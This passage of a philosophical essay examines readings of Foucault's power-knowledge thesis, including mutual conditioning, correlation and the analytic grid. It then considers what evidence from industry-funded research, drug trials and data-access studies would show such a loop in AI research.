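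Joseph Rouse sees power and knowledge as spread across changing networks. Nobody simply possesses either one. A teacher's authority over a pupil, for example, depends on parents, employers and other teachers acting in ways that support it. In *Standpoint Theories Reconsidered*, Rouse argues that such alignments of people's actions affect which parts of the world people can notice, and who can notice them. When people settle a question, they also change the situation, raising new questions and realigning the relations of power. He sees no reason to expect this process to reach an equilibrium.

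One of his examples is sexual harassment, a term American feminists began to use in the mid-1970s. Before that, a woman who left her job because of her supervisor's advances had no accepted name for what had happened. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that such harassment could be unlawful discrimination even if the woman had suffered no economic loss. Many employers wrote policies and set up complaint procedures, which gave some managers new authority and produced records for researchers to study.

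This history makes it hard to say that power always comes first *in time*. Supervisors already had power over the women, but that power had mostly helped to hide the pattern. The women who named it had little authority at work, and what they learned by comparing their experiences later gave other women a legal claim. A defender of priority could reply that the women's movement was itself a form of power, but the movement had grown partly through what its members learned from one another, so the same question arises about which came first there. In the French survey, by contrast, state authority clearly came before the map, so the order varies from case to case.

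Deleuze could accept all this, because an immanent cause does not have to come before its effect. He argues that power has primacy because it explains something about knowledge that knowledge alone can't. He thinks that what people can see and what they can say are too different for either to account for the other. For instance, a doctor sees a restless man on a ward and a textbook defines mania, but the sight of the man doesn't supply the word. Since hospitals match sights with words all the time, something else must bring them together. For Deleuze this is power, which makes people visible and makes them talk, though it does not itself see or speak.

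This argument works only if there is such a gulf between seeing and speaking. Deleuze mentions that Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher of perception, didn't have this problem because he saw speaking as linked to seeing. If Merleau-Ponty is right, there is no gulf for power to bridge. Even if the gulf exists, power may not be the only thing that bridges it. Doctors also match descriptions to patients by finding out which treatments work, and that depends on the patients' bodies as well as on who is in charge.

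The texts don't give power priority either. Deleuze says that one sentence in *The History of Sexuality*, on techniques of knowledge and strategies of power, contains his whole account. He matches its phrases to immanence, difference in kind and mutual presupposition, which leaves nothing in it to support the primacy of power. Four pages earlier, Foucault describes dependence in both directions when he calls power relations immediate effects of the inequalities within other relationships, including knowledge relationships, and also internal conditions of these relationships.

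Kelly's answer fits these passages better if we take it as a claim about the relation in general. It doesn't hold for every episode, because the authority behind the land survey did more to produce the first map than any earlier map did to produce that authority. Kelly himself says Foucault argued in his 1970 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France that discourses only come about "within and because of systems of exclusion", and "because of" gives exclusion at least some explanatory priority.

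Alcoff's position does not settle the dispute, because someone could think that power comes first and still agree that knowledge needs its own analysis, as Deleuze does when he calls the effect autonomous. But her position does limit how fundamental power can be, since the world must still affect what people know.

Rouse gives the best reason to stop looking for a general answer, which is that in a network with many loops the starting point depends on where a historian begins. But his account may make knowledge look more like power than it is. In his chapter for *The Cambridge Companion to Foucault* (2005), he explains that Foucault discussed power more directly than knowledge, so he bases his account of knowledge largely on the remarks about power. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but it is also part of the reason the two look similar. One difference between them is that a measurement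 of a field can remain correct after everyone has stopped using it, whereas a network of authority can collapse when people stop cooperating.

The most defensible view is that neither power nor knowledge has general priority, although one may matter much more than the other in a particular case. Historians can then ask which influence was stronger at which time. Deleuze's version makes that question hard to investigate, because he held in January that power can be known only through relations of knowledge. If so, historians could find no archival evidence of power at work before knowledge had given it a form, and the claim that power comes first would have to rest on philosophical argument alone.

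### Explaining practices by their useful effects

Critics sometimes object that Foucault explains practices by their usefulness, which social scientists call functionalism. A functionalist might say, for example, that a society has schools because schools keep it stable. But a useful effect comes after the practice, so it can't have caused the practice. Mutual conditioning seems to invite this mistake, because someone who notices that some knowledge was useful to those in power can easily conclude that it existed for that reason.

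Brenner (1994) argues in *Foucault's new functionalism*, a title borrowed from a phrase of Deleuze's, that Foucault did analyse functions, though in an unusual way. Foucault used the word *dispositif* for a mixed collection of laws, buildings, scientific statements and administrative measures that together answer an urgent need. Older functionalists had looked for needs common to all societies and explained institutions by their benefits. According to Brenner, Foucault rejected both approaches and tied each *dispositif* to its own historical situation. But he also refused to explain systematically what caused disciplinary power to replace what came before it.

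In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault says of capitalism that societies could not have managed large numbers of people without a growing system of production to support and employ them, and that techniques for making these people useful sped up the accumulation of capital. Brenner calls this functional interdependence because neither process is subordinate to the other. The problem is that the account, as it stands, shows that each process helped the other but doesn't explain why anyone adopted the techniques or kept them.

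The loop over time can supply what is missing. A mill owner in 1800 could not have introduced a strict timetable because of the profits it would bring in 1820. But he could have introduced it because a neighbour's output had risen, and kept it because his own rose the following year. In both cases an earlier effect influences a later decision. A historian can therefore explain a practice by its useful effects if there is evidence that people noticed those effects, or that some process eliminated the mills without timetables. Foucault seldom provides this evidence, so the objection is often a fair criticism of his histories, but it does not refute the reading.

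Prison reform is a more promising case. Kelly takes Foucault to argue that talk of reform has accompanied the prison from the beginning and sustains it by providing a constant excuse for failure. Each time prisons fail, somebody can say that better management would fix them. This explanation does not require that anyone benefit from crime. Knowledge of the prison's faults leads to proposals, and the proposals persuade governments to repair the prison when they might otherwise have abandoned it. A historian could check whether legislators who were losing faith in prisons changed their minds when they heard a plan for better ones.

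Brenner also objects that an account of power as a system of functions can describe resistance only as a malfunction, and loses sight of the projects and experiences of the people who resist. This is a serious weakness in an account made up entirely of functions, but the loop need not have it. Farmers who hide a field from the surveyor have their own reasons, and hiding it affects both what officials know and what they can do next.

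### A reading that seems to fit every history

Mutual conditioning may also be too easy to confirm. If authority came before a science, a defender can say that power produced knowledge, and if the science came first, that knowledge produced power. If they appeared together, the defender can say that they constituted each other. If a historian finds only one of them, the defender can say that the other may be hidden.

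The objection succeeds against the general statement that power and knowledge condition each other, which rules out almost nothing until someone specifies the power, the knowledge and the period. A claim about a particular loop can be shown to be false. Suppose a historian says that the registers of the French land survey increased the state's hold over landowners. She would be wrong if officials never consulted the registers, or if tax collection improved just as much in districts the surveyors had not yet reached.

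Many histories also contain no loop. Scientists mostly overlooked Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity until 1900, so during those years it probably added little more to anyone's power than the birdwatcher's notebook did. Influence can also run in only one direction. If a ministry demands monthly returns from every school and then files them unread, it has used its power to produce information that does not add to its power.

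Testing a loop therefore requires accurate dates. Hacking acknowledged that Foucault's facts were sometimes wrong and often overgeneralized, but he thought the histories were memorable and that readers could add the corrections at leisure. That is reasonable if we read the books for new ways of thinking about madness or prisons, but too generous if we read them as evidence that power and knowledge depend on each other, because moving the date of a register or a law by twenty years can reverse the order of cause and effect.

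## The correlation reading: a pattern to look for

On the correlation reading, Foucault claims only a pattern, such as registers and authority spreading in the same decades, and leaves its explanation open. Historians may be able to show such a pattern even when they cannot date a register precisely enough to say whether it caused someone's authority or resulted from it.

### Two meanings of "correlation"

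In statistics, two things correlate if they tend to vary together. Imagine 100 hospitals, half of which have a doctor who visits every day. Of the 50 with daily visits, 34 keep registers of their patients, compared with only 16 of the other 50. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no such tendency, is 0.36. The pattern has exceptions, since 32 of the hospitals have daily visits or registers but not both.

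In an older sense, two terms are correlatives if neither can apply without the other. The Anglo-Norman Dictionary's *corelatif* quotes an English law report of 1313, written in law French, in which lordship and tenure are correlatives because one cannot begin without the other. Creditor and debtor are another such pair. ICAR's *Correlative terms* (2025), from a French dictionary of argumentation, describes these pairs as linked by immediate inference, so if A is the mother of B, then B is the child of A. No survey is needed to establish that every creditor has a debtor, because a creditor without one would be a contradiction.

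Correlatives can still have a causal history. A woman exists before her daughter and helps bring her into existence, but she becomes a mother only by having a child. The older sense does rule out identity, since nobody can be both the creditor and the debtor in a single loan.

A statistical correlation can only be calculated between things that vary. If power is everywhere, as Foucault says, and always brings knowledge with it, then every case a historian examines will contain both, and the correlation between their presence is undefined. A statistical version of the thesis therefore has to be about kinds or amounts of power and knowledge, for example whether closer supervision goes with fuller records.

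### *Constitution corrélative*

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault says that there is no power relation without the "correlative constitution" of a field of knowledge. This phrase is close to the French, *constitution corrélative d'un champ de savoir*, where *constitution* means forming or putting together, as when a clerk compiles a file. Other translation choices have been questioned. *Beyond Discipline and Punish* (2014), a Progressive Geographies blog post, objects even to the book's English title. It prefers "survey" for the first verb of *Surveiller et punir* because "survey" means both to oversee and to catalogue.

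A dictionary can't settle what Foucault meant, because the French adjective is as ambiguous as the English one. *Histoire du terme corrélation dans la grammaire française* (Mignon, 2009) reports that the Académie française first recorded the noun *corrélation* in 1718. Its philosophical sense then survives as the general definition, a relation between two things that imply each other. In everyday use the word now means only that things happen at the same time, but it can also mean that an effect depends on its cause.

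The rest of Foucault's sentence is more helpful, because he has just said that power and *savoir* "directly imply one another", which is almost the philosophical definition of *corrélation*. He also allows no exceptions, whereas a statistical tendency can hold despite many.

Foucault uses a related phrase a few pages earlier in the same chapter, when he discusses *Punishment and Social Structure* (1939), in which Georg Rusche and Otto Kirchheimer connected each system of punishment with an economic system. Physical punishments increased under feudalism, for instance, because money was scarce and the body was often the only property a court could reach. Forced labour declined under industrial capitalism, which needed a free labour market. Foucault calls this a "strict correlation", meaning that punishments changed in step with the economy. He has reservations about it and keeps only the general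 idea that punishment belongs to a political economy of the body.

A little later he describes the modern soul as the "present correlative" of a technology of power over the body, then says that the functioning of power continually *produces* this soul. So when Foucault calls something a correlative of power, he may also be claiming that power caused it.

Foucault's phrase "correlative constitution" is therefore poor evidence for the correlation reading, despite the shared word. It most naturally means that a power relation and a field of knowledge come into being together and need each other, which is a stronger claim than his histories can support. Lordship and tenure go together by definition, because they are two sides of one legal relation. A warder's authority over a prisoner does not come with a field of knowledge by definition, so Foucault has to show that the two go together. Even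 if he found a thousand prisons that kept registers, he would not have shown that a prison without one was impossible.

### Reason and confinement

The weaker reading suits *History of Madness* (1961) much better. Kelly finds three major changes in the book's account of Europe between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the Renaissance, people who had seen madness as an alien force to be expelled began to respect it as a form of wisdom. In the seventeenth century, thinkers prized reason above all else, and the authorities shut the mad away. At the end of the eighteenth century, reformers claimed to liberate the mad, but in Foucault's view they were trying to eliminate madness by understanding it completely and curing it with medicine.

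Foucault writes such a history of the seventeenth century when he puts a passage from Descartes's *Meditations* (1641) beside a royal edict of 1656. Descartes looks for reasons to doubt what he believes, but quickly dismisses the thought that he might be mad. The edict founded the Hôpital Général in Paris, which confined beggars and the unemployed as well as the mad. Foucault treats both as ways of excluding madness, but does not suggest that Descartes influenced the edict.

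Some readers concluded that Foucault was an idealist, someone who thinks ideas drive history. Kelly calls this a misreading, because the book merely notes that ideas and institutions changed together and gives causal priority to neither. But Kelly also says that ideas about reason affected thousands of lives and thereby altered the structure of society, which is a causal claim. The two statements are compatible, since ideas can influence institutions without having causal priority. Still, they show how hard it is to describe such a history without making causal claims.

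This restraint keeps the claim within the evidence. An archive may contain the edict, the admissions register and the philosophical treatise, all with dates, but it seldom contains a document that explains how one led to another. The dated documents are enough to support a claim that institutions and ideas changed in the same half-century, and that claim would still be true if a register were misdated by twenty years.

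But *History of Madness* is a weak guide to what Foucault meant by power-knowledge. He had not yet begun to use the term when he wrote it, and, as Kelly notes, the book does not examine the political forces at work in the history of madness. By 1975 Foucault was saying outright that power produces knowledge, a statement that anyone who accepts the correlation reading has to treat as a slip.

### What a common cause could explain

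Two things can also change together because something else affects them both. Suppose that 50 of the imaginary hospitals are rich and 50 are poor, and that they are distributed as follows:

| | Hospitals with daily visits | Of these, keep registers | Hospitals without daily visits | Of these, keep registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 40 | 32 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Poor | 10 | 2 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
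| All | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

Within each group, rich or poor, hospitals with daily visits are no more likely to keep registers than those without. The correlation comes entirely from money, which pays for both doctors and clerks. A historian who saw only the bottom row might think that medical authority and medical records supported each other, when in these hospitals neither had any effect on the other.

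Foucault was looking for something like a common cause. One of his rules of method in *Discipline and Punish* is to ask whether the history of penal law and the history of the human sciences have a "common matrix", instead of treating them as two separate series. He thought that they did, and that it was a technology of power, which would make power part of the explanation of knowledge. If the common cause were money, as in the hospitals, power and knowledge might have little to do with each other. The correlation reading doesn't distinguish Foucault's hypothesis from this one, which would make the correlation uninteresting.

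The archive may also exaggerate the pattern. A prison that kept files on its inmates leaves historians plenty to read, but a landlord who bullied his tenants and wrote nothing down may leave no trace. If historians find power mostly where somebody kept records, they will overestimate how often power and knowledge occurred together.

### Power and knowledge as a grid

Foucault gave a more careful version of the idea in his lecture "What Is Critique?" to the Société française de philosophie on 27 May 1978. The French magazine *Vacarme* reprinted an extract as *N'être pas tellement gouvernés* (2004) and complained that the editors of his collected shorter writings had left the lecture out. The English text in Foucault's *The Politics of Truth* (2007) is a transcript that lacks a few sentences where someone turned over the tape.

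In the lecture, Foucault proposes to begin with particular cases in which a historian can find connections between coercion and knowledge. He distinguishes this from an approach he associates with Habermas, among others, which asks whether a form of knowledge is legitimate and what domination it has led to. He now uses *savoir* to mean whatever procedures and effects of knowledge people accept in a given field at a given time, and "power" to mean a range of particular mechanisms that seem likely to induce behaviour or discourse. "Knowledge and power are only an analytical grid," he says. The two words don't name entities or forces, and the historian has to specify at each step which piece of knowledge and which mechanism of power are involved.

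Monomania was a diagnosis that French psychiatrists of the early nineteenth century gave to people who seemed sane except on one subject. A historian using the grid would ask how courts came to accept the diagnosis, and how locking someone up came to look like medical treatment. Foucault sets aside the question of whether anyone really had monomania, so that the historian's own opinion of the diagnosis does not decide what gets studied.

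Deleuze also thought that only analysis could separate power from knowledge, but he held that the two differ in kind. Using the grid doesn't require that view. Unlike the statistical version of the correlation reading, the grid doesn't predict how often a historian will find a connection. It also allows causal explanation. Foucault says that nothing could be more foreign to his analysis than rejecting causality. He rejects only the demand that every explanation lead back to a single deep cause, such as economics or demography, that made the outcome unavoidable. He wants explanations that trace a network of many causes, some of them circular.

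He doesn't keep to this modest position for long. Immediately after introducing the grid, he says that nothing can exist as an element of knowledge unless it follows certain rules and has the coercive effects, or at least the incentives, of what people accept as scientific or rational. He adds that nothing can work as a mechanism of power unless its procedures and aims can be validated within some system of knowledge. If these are definitions, the grid guarantees that power and knowledge will appear together, just as counting only couples as dancers guarantees that nobody dances alone. If they are claims about the world, they repeat the universal claims of 1975, and a birdwatcher's private notebook is still a counterexample to them.

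The discussion after the lecture did not resolve this. The philosopher Henri Birault asked whether power and knowledge might have a common essence. Foucault replied "Absolutely", though he then described an interwoven network rather than an essence. He said that even putting someone to death implies know-how (*savoir-faire*). That is true, but strangling a rival requires no organized field of knowledge. If know-how is enough, the claim that power always involves knowledge means only that people who do things know how to do them.

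Another member of the audience, Noël Mouloud, argued that the link between a science and the powers that use it is important but "contingent". Foucault answered that he would leave happy if someone could prove that there was a good science, both true and free of "nasty power". The challenge was unfair, because Mouloud's point requires only that such a science could exist. Mouloud replied that he was not claiming so much. He granted that the historical connection was strong, but said that oppressive powers usually prefer myths to science, as when racists relied on a false genetics.

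The example of racism also shows that the grid does not separate true claims from false ones. Where people accepted the false genetics, it counts as *savoir* by Foucault's definition, just as real genetics does. A historian can use the grid to study how each supported laws on marriage or sterilization, but needs another method to determine which was false.

### Whether a grid can be wrong

Lines of latitude are neither true nor false, although people can use them to make false claims, such as that Lyon is north of Paris. If power-knowledge is a grid of this kind, no historical discovery could refute it.

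However, some grids depend on facts. For centuries, doctors classified patients by the balance of four humours in their bodies. This grid also organized observations, but it was wrong because health does not depend on such a balance. Foucault's grid assumes only that historians can identify particular mechanisms of power and particular pieces of knowledge, and can sometimes find connections between them. His work on schools and hospitals shows that they can.

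The grid is more likely to be unhelpful than wrong. It would be unhelpful if it found power-knowledge everywhere, in a prison psychologist's report and a list of swallows alike, without showing the historian how they differ. It could also draw attention away from what mattered most. For example, an 1875 French law required individual cells in the departmental prisons, as many prison experts had recommended, but few were built for decades, largely because local councils did not want to pay for them. A historian who looked only for links between penal theory and control over prisoners might never look at the councils' accounts. A defender could reply that accounts are a kind of knowledge and that refusing money is an exercise of power, but if the grid covers everything, it no longer helps historians decide where to look.

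The correlation reading is useful when it leads historians to connections they can check and would otherwise have missed. For example, Foucault compared school registers with hospital registers, which historians of education and of medicine might never have read together.

### The readings compared

The table includes both forms of mutual conditioning and both forms of the correlation reading. A counterexample to causal conditioning or statistical correlation can refute only a claim about particular institutions, because neither reading implies that the connection always holds.

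| Reading | Claim | What it entails | Best text in its favour | Conceivable counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict identity | Power and knowledge are one thing. | Whatever is true of one is true of the other. | "Truth is already power" (*Truth and Power*) | A psychologist's report is inaccurate, but the authority to delay a prisoner's release cannot be accurate or inaccurate. |
| Reduction | Knowledge is nothing but an effect of power. | Once we know whose power produced a belief, there is no further question of whether it is right. | "All knowledge rests upon injustice" ("Nietzsche, Genealogy, History") | A compulsory census would have given a lower figure if fewer people had lived in the country. |
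| Causal conditioning | Power and knowledge help to produce each other over time. | A change in either can make a later difference to the other. | Power and knowledge "regularly reinforce one another" (*Panopticism*) | A ministry demands returns from every school and never reads them. |
| Constitutive conditioning | Each is part of what the other consists of. | Neither can exist without the other, even briefly. | Knowledge must "presuppose and constitute at the same time" power relations (*Discipline and Punish*) | A mugger threatens a stranger without relying on any organized field of knowledge. |
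| Statistical correlation | Kinds of power and kinds of knowledge tend to occur and change together. | Finding one makes finding the other more likely, whatever the cause. | *History of Madness*, as Kelly describes it | Hospitals with daily visits turn out to keep registers no more often than hospitals without them. |
| Analytic grid | The two terms tell historians what to look for and do not name entities. | Historians must specify the mechanism and the piece of knowledge in each case. | "Only an analytical grid" ("What Is Critique?") | Prison cells remain unbuilt for lack of money, which would make the grid unhelpful there rather than false. |

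## What evidence would show power-knowledge in AI research

A strong case for power-knowledge in AI research would have to show that a change in someone's power altered what people could know, that the resulting knowledge gave someone a new way to act on others, and that this action produced further knowledge. It is not enough to show that AI companies have power and produce a great deal of knowledge about their own models. Those facts fit almost any reading of Foucault's thesis, and they also fit the view that power and knowledge have little to do with each other.

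An invented law can illustrate the three steps. A parliament gives approved researchers the right to see AI companies' records of how people misuse their products. The researchers discover that scammers rarely use chatbots to first contact victims, and mostly use them to keep a conversation going for weeks. A regulator then orders the companies to look for this pattern and suspend the accounts that fit it. Nobody could have given that order before the researchers found the pattern. The suspensions create new records, from which researchers learn how scammers change their methods to avoid detection. This is the loop over time, in which power and knowledge each depend on an earlier state of the other.

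Any of the steps can fail even when the story sounds right. The first fails if researchers could have learned the same thing by interviewing victims. The second fails if the regulator had drafted the order a year earlier and added a reference to the research afterwards. The third fails if nobody reads the suspension records.

The first step alone supports Foucault's mildest claim, that power produces knowledge, and the second alone supports only the familiar saying that knowledge is power. Together they are evidence for causal conditioning, because they show that power and knowledge each depend on the other. The third step shows that the process continues. Finding only that the most heavily regulated topics are also the most studied would support the statistical version of the correlation reading. The analytic grid makes no prediction, so success at all three steps could show only that the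 grid had been useful.

Showing reduction would require evidence that the researchers would have reported the same pattern whatever the records contained. Showing constitutive conditioning would require an argument about what the regulator's authority consists of. For instance, if a statute lets the regulator ban "high-risk" models, the regulator may not have that power until somebody defines high risk.

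No observation could establish that power and knowledge are strictly identical. Finding that they always rose and fell together would show only that they were coextensive. The finding about swindlers also differs from the regulator's authority in that only the finding can be inaccurate, and no further observation would remove that difference.

### Four simpler explanations

Sponsors may favour convenient results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can do this without fraud. A company can choose from a varied group of scientists and fund those whose honest work already suits it, a practice the paper calls "industrial selection".

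Researchers can also apply different standards to benefits and harms. Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold of 0.1 when they reported benefits to users' well-being, which accepts results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. Joint studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election used stricter corrections for testing many outcomes. In one study, leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, but the corrected p-value of 0.076 was too high to count as significant, though it would have met the threshold used for well-being. The problem is the inconsistency, since correcting for many tests is good practice.

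Experts may also influence policy without power-knowledge being involved. Suppose a ministry asks a toxicologist about a solvent, the toxicologist says it damages the liver, and the ministry bans it. The advice affected how the ministry used its power, but the ministry could already ban solvents, and the toxicologist's knowledge may not have depended on the ministry. Evidence of power-knowledge would have to show that somebody's authority helped to create the advice, and that the advice made possible more than another use of an existing power.

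A third factor may drive both research and authority. The release of a popular chatbot could bring money into laboratories and also lead a government to set up an AI office, just as money paid for both the doctors and the registers in the imaginary hospitals. Researchers can check this by looking at topics that received the same money and attention but no new authority.

Finally, a real danger may prompt both the research and the rules. If a model began to help people make poisons, chemists would study the problem and legislators would restrict the model, even if neither group paid attention to the other. If this explanation is right, research and rules should both increase with the danger. That is hard to test because we often learn how large a danger is from that same research. An independent measure, such as hospital admissions for poisoning, would help.

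These explanations can be true alongside power-knowledge, since a real danger or a sponsor's money could start a loop. But power-knowledge has to explain something they don't.

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to choose between such explanations. They examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough for the journal to expect disclosure. These papers had about twice the impact of the others, and policy documents referred to them more often. Industry ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on the platforms' own dynamics.

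One possible explanation, which would fit power-knowledge, is that the companies turned researchers' attention from their products to their users, and that governments followed. Another is that scientists who already studied users were more willing to work with the companies, and that access to better data gave their work greater impact. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show that funding redirects attention, and that the reason for the greater impact is unclear.

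### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has much better evidence of a sponsorship effect, because most clinical trial reports state who paid and many trials are similar enough to compare. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers often study industry funding as if it were a treatment and the integrity of medical research were the outcome.

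The largest synthesis is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared more than 8,000 trials. The papers set industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices beside studies with other funding. The main pooled figures are as follows:

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
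|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it. Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. They were more often satisfactory on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. An editor who checked only for the usual faults would therefore miss the bias. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

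The pooled figures compare trials of different products, and companies might fund better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials Wyeth paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without that involvement.

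Companies tested more effective drugs and chose weaker drugs to compare them with, so the raw association between funding and results mixes several influences. Oostrom's comparison holds the drugs constant. Most of the effect that remained came from publication bias, as trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which made it harder to hide a trial.

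Cochrane's risk ratios are strong evidence of a sponsorship effect, but they fall well short of showing power-knowledge. A company that decides whether its researchers may publish is exercising power over them, but leaving a disappointing trial unpublished only withholds knowledge, which the juridical model can describe. Companies also produce knowledge by paying for trials that nobody else would run. A risk ratio doesn't measure this, because it only compares the results of trials that exist. Ratios of exactly 1.00 would have been evidence against a sponsorship effect, but drug companies might still have been gaining power from accurate trials and using it to learn more.

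The figures also don't measure what the sponsored results lead to. Oostrom roughly estimates that if people discounted these results properly, approvals of psychiatric drugs would fall by 10% and prescriptions by 8% to 18%. This suggests that the results influence regulators and doctors, but the estimate matters only if regulators and doctors don't already discount sponsored results. It also doesn't show that anyone gained a new way to act on patients, or that the extra prescriptions led to further research.

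### Documents, interviews and natural experiments

Documents are most useful for establishing the order of events. If a regulator's first draft contains a rule that researchers proposed a month later, their proposal can't have caused the rule. Minutes and successive drafts are better evidence than the published rule, because officials can add citations to a decision they have already made.

Documents can also show why certain knowledge does not exist. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss internal papers that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The employees alleged that, to avoid trouble with regulators, company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality devices. Meta said that if any such evidence was deleted, it was to protect children's privacy. A dated instruction could show that the company's power limited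 what its researchers knew, though leakers choose which documents to release.

Another method is to compare research before and after a change in access. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number had grown by a median of 25% a year. In 2023 Twitter closed its academic programme and priced its top level of access at $42,000 a month, and the number of studies then fell by 13%. The timing suggests that the company's control over its data affected what researchers could study. But the platform was also changing in other ways, and some researchers may have lost interest in it. Much of the work published in 2024 probably used data from before the change, so the full effect could be larger.

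A natural experiment adds a comparison group. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) studied access to confidential US Census Bureau records on firms and workers. Economists had to analyse these records in person, at the Bureau's headquarters or in a secure centre, and 31 centres opened around the country between 1994 and 2019. They followed 10,060 economists who worked with data and compared those whose institution had gained a centre with those who had none nearby.

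After a centre opened, local economists' use of the confidential data rose by about 118% of the average, though from a very low level. They published about 18% more papers in leading journals, and policy documents cited more of their work. Their output had not been rising faster than others' before the opening, and theoretical economists at the same institutions, who had little use for the data, did not benefit. Even economists who never used the data published more, apparently because they learned from the work of those who did.

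The study also shows how interviews can help. Nagaraj and Tranchero used nine interviews to find out why centres opened where and when they did. They learned that the timing often depended on accidents, such as a change in a university's leadership, and that one of the funders wanted to spread the centres evenly around the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley already had a centre. The interviews also suggested further comparisons, which the two economists tested statistically. By contrast, an official's statement that research changed a policy is weak evidence on its own, because people remember selectively and may want to justify their decisions.

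This is very good evidence for the first step, since the Bureau's decisions about access changed what economists published. The policy citations could reflect ordinary expert influence. There is also a hint of the third step, because users of the centres helped redesign the Bureau's databases and create a new survey of how firms are managed. Firms that answered the survey would then have supplied new knowledge. But Nagaraj and Tranchero mention these changes only as background and don't measure whether the centres caused them.

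### An invented example with numbers

Suppose the invented law opens company data on ten risk topics, such as fraud and dangerous medical advice. Researchers publish 12 papers a year on these topics before the law and 30 a year a few years later. On ten comparable topics that the law doesn't cover, the number rises from 12 to 15.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten topics with mandatory data access | 12 | 30 | +18 |
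| Ten comparable topics without it | 12 | 15 | +3 |

Papers on the covered topics rose by 30 − 12 = 18 a year and papers on the other topics by 15 − 12 = 3, a difference of 15. If the covered topics would have grown as much as the others without the law, the law was responsible for 15 of their 18 extra papers a year.

That condition may be false. Parliament probably chose the ten topics because people were already worried about them, so research on them might have grown faster even without a law. Figures for earlier years would show whether it was already growing faster. With only 12 papers spread over ten topics, one scandal could also account for much of the increase.

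The law may have affected the comparison topics too. If three of the 30 papers came from researchers who would otherwise have written about topics the law does not cover, those topics would have had 18 papers without the law. If the two groups are comparable, the covered topics would also have had 18. The law would then have added 12 papers on the covered topics rather than 15, and only nine overall, raising the total from 36 to 45.

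Even a reliable figure of 15 would support only the first step, and only partly, because it counts papers without showing whether they contain anything new or true. For the second step, a researcher would need to find out whether regulators gave more orders based on patterns in the data, like the order to suspend swindlers' accounts, on the topics covered. The third step would require later papers to use records those orders had created.

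### Findings that would count against the thesis

Since mutual conditioning is easy to fit to almost any history, researchers should say in advance which results would count as failure. These findings would all be evidence against a loop in a particular field:

- Researchers gain access to company data and reach the same conclusions they had reached without it.
- Research grows just as fast on topics where nobody's access or authority has changed.
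- Regulators give the same orders on topics that researchers have studied closely and on topics they have neglected.
- Officials act on the findings, but nobody learns anything from the results.
- Research and rules both follow an independent measure of the danger, and it makes no difference who controls the data.

The last finding would favour the real-danger explanation. Each of the others would show that the loop fails at some point, or suggest that something else was responsible.

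Failing to find a loop between power and knowledge in some fields would not show that power-knowledge is absent everywhere, and finding one in research on fraud would not confirm Foucault's claim that *no* knowledge exists without power relations. Researchers who look only at fields where they expect to find a loop will overestimate how common loops are, so they should include some fields where they expect to find none.

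### Why a loop would not make the research false

If the evidence supported all three steps, the finding about swindlers would depend on a law and would have given a regulator new power over people's accounts. The finding would still be true if swindlers do use chatbots mainly to prolong conversations. Victims' messages or police files could help settle whether they do.

Foucault took the same view of psychiatry in the January 1984 interview in *Ethics*. He said that psychiatry's connection with institutions of power "in no way impugns the scientific validity" of the field, but doesn't endorse it either. He complained that when people hear of a relationship between truth and power, they reply, "So it isn't truth after all!"

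How far we should trust the results depends partly on how the power operates. If a sponsor hides unfavourable trials, readers have good reason to be cautious, because the published trials are no longer a fair sample. Even then, readers can't tell from the bias alone which results are wrong, and Effexor may really work better than Prozac. A law that opens company records can make research *more* reliable, because other people can check it. Hiding trials and opening records are both exercises of power that change what people know, so we can't decide whether to believe a result just by finding power behind it.

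Critics of AI companies also need some results they can rely on. In the same interview, Foucault pointed out that the ecological movement had often used knowledge of nature to oppose technologies that claimed scientific support. An activist who dismissed all research as a product of power could not use any of it to show that a chatbot was harming people.

### AI literacy as power-knowledge

Some writers apply Foucault's term to AI without this kind of evidence. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that large language models are a new "apparatus of power-knowledge". The models learn from texts dominated by established institutions, the English language and Western sources, and their answers reflect this distribution of authority. Lund and Teel say most AI literacy courses train people to be careful consumers of these answers. They want courses to also teach people to question the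 systems and take part in governing them.

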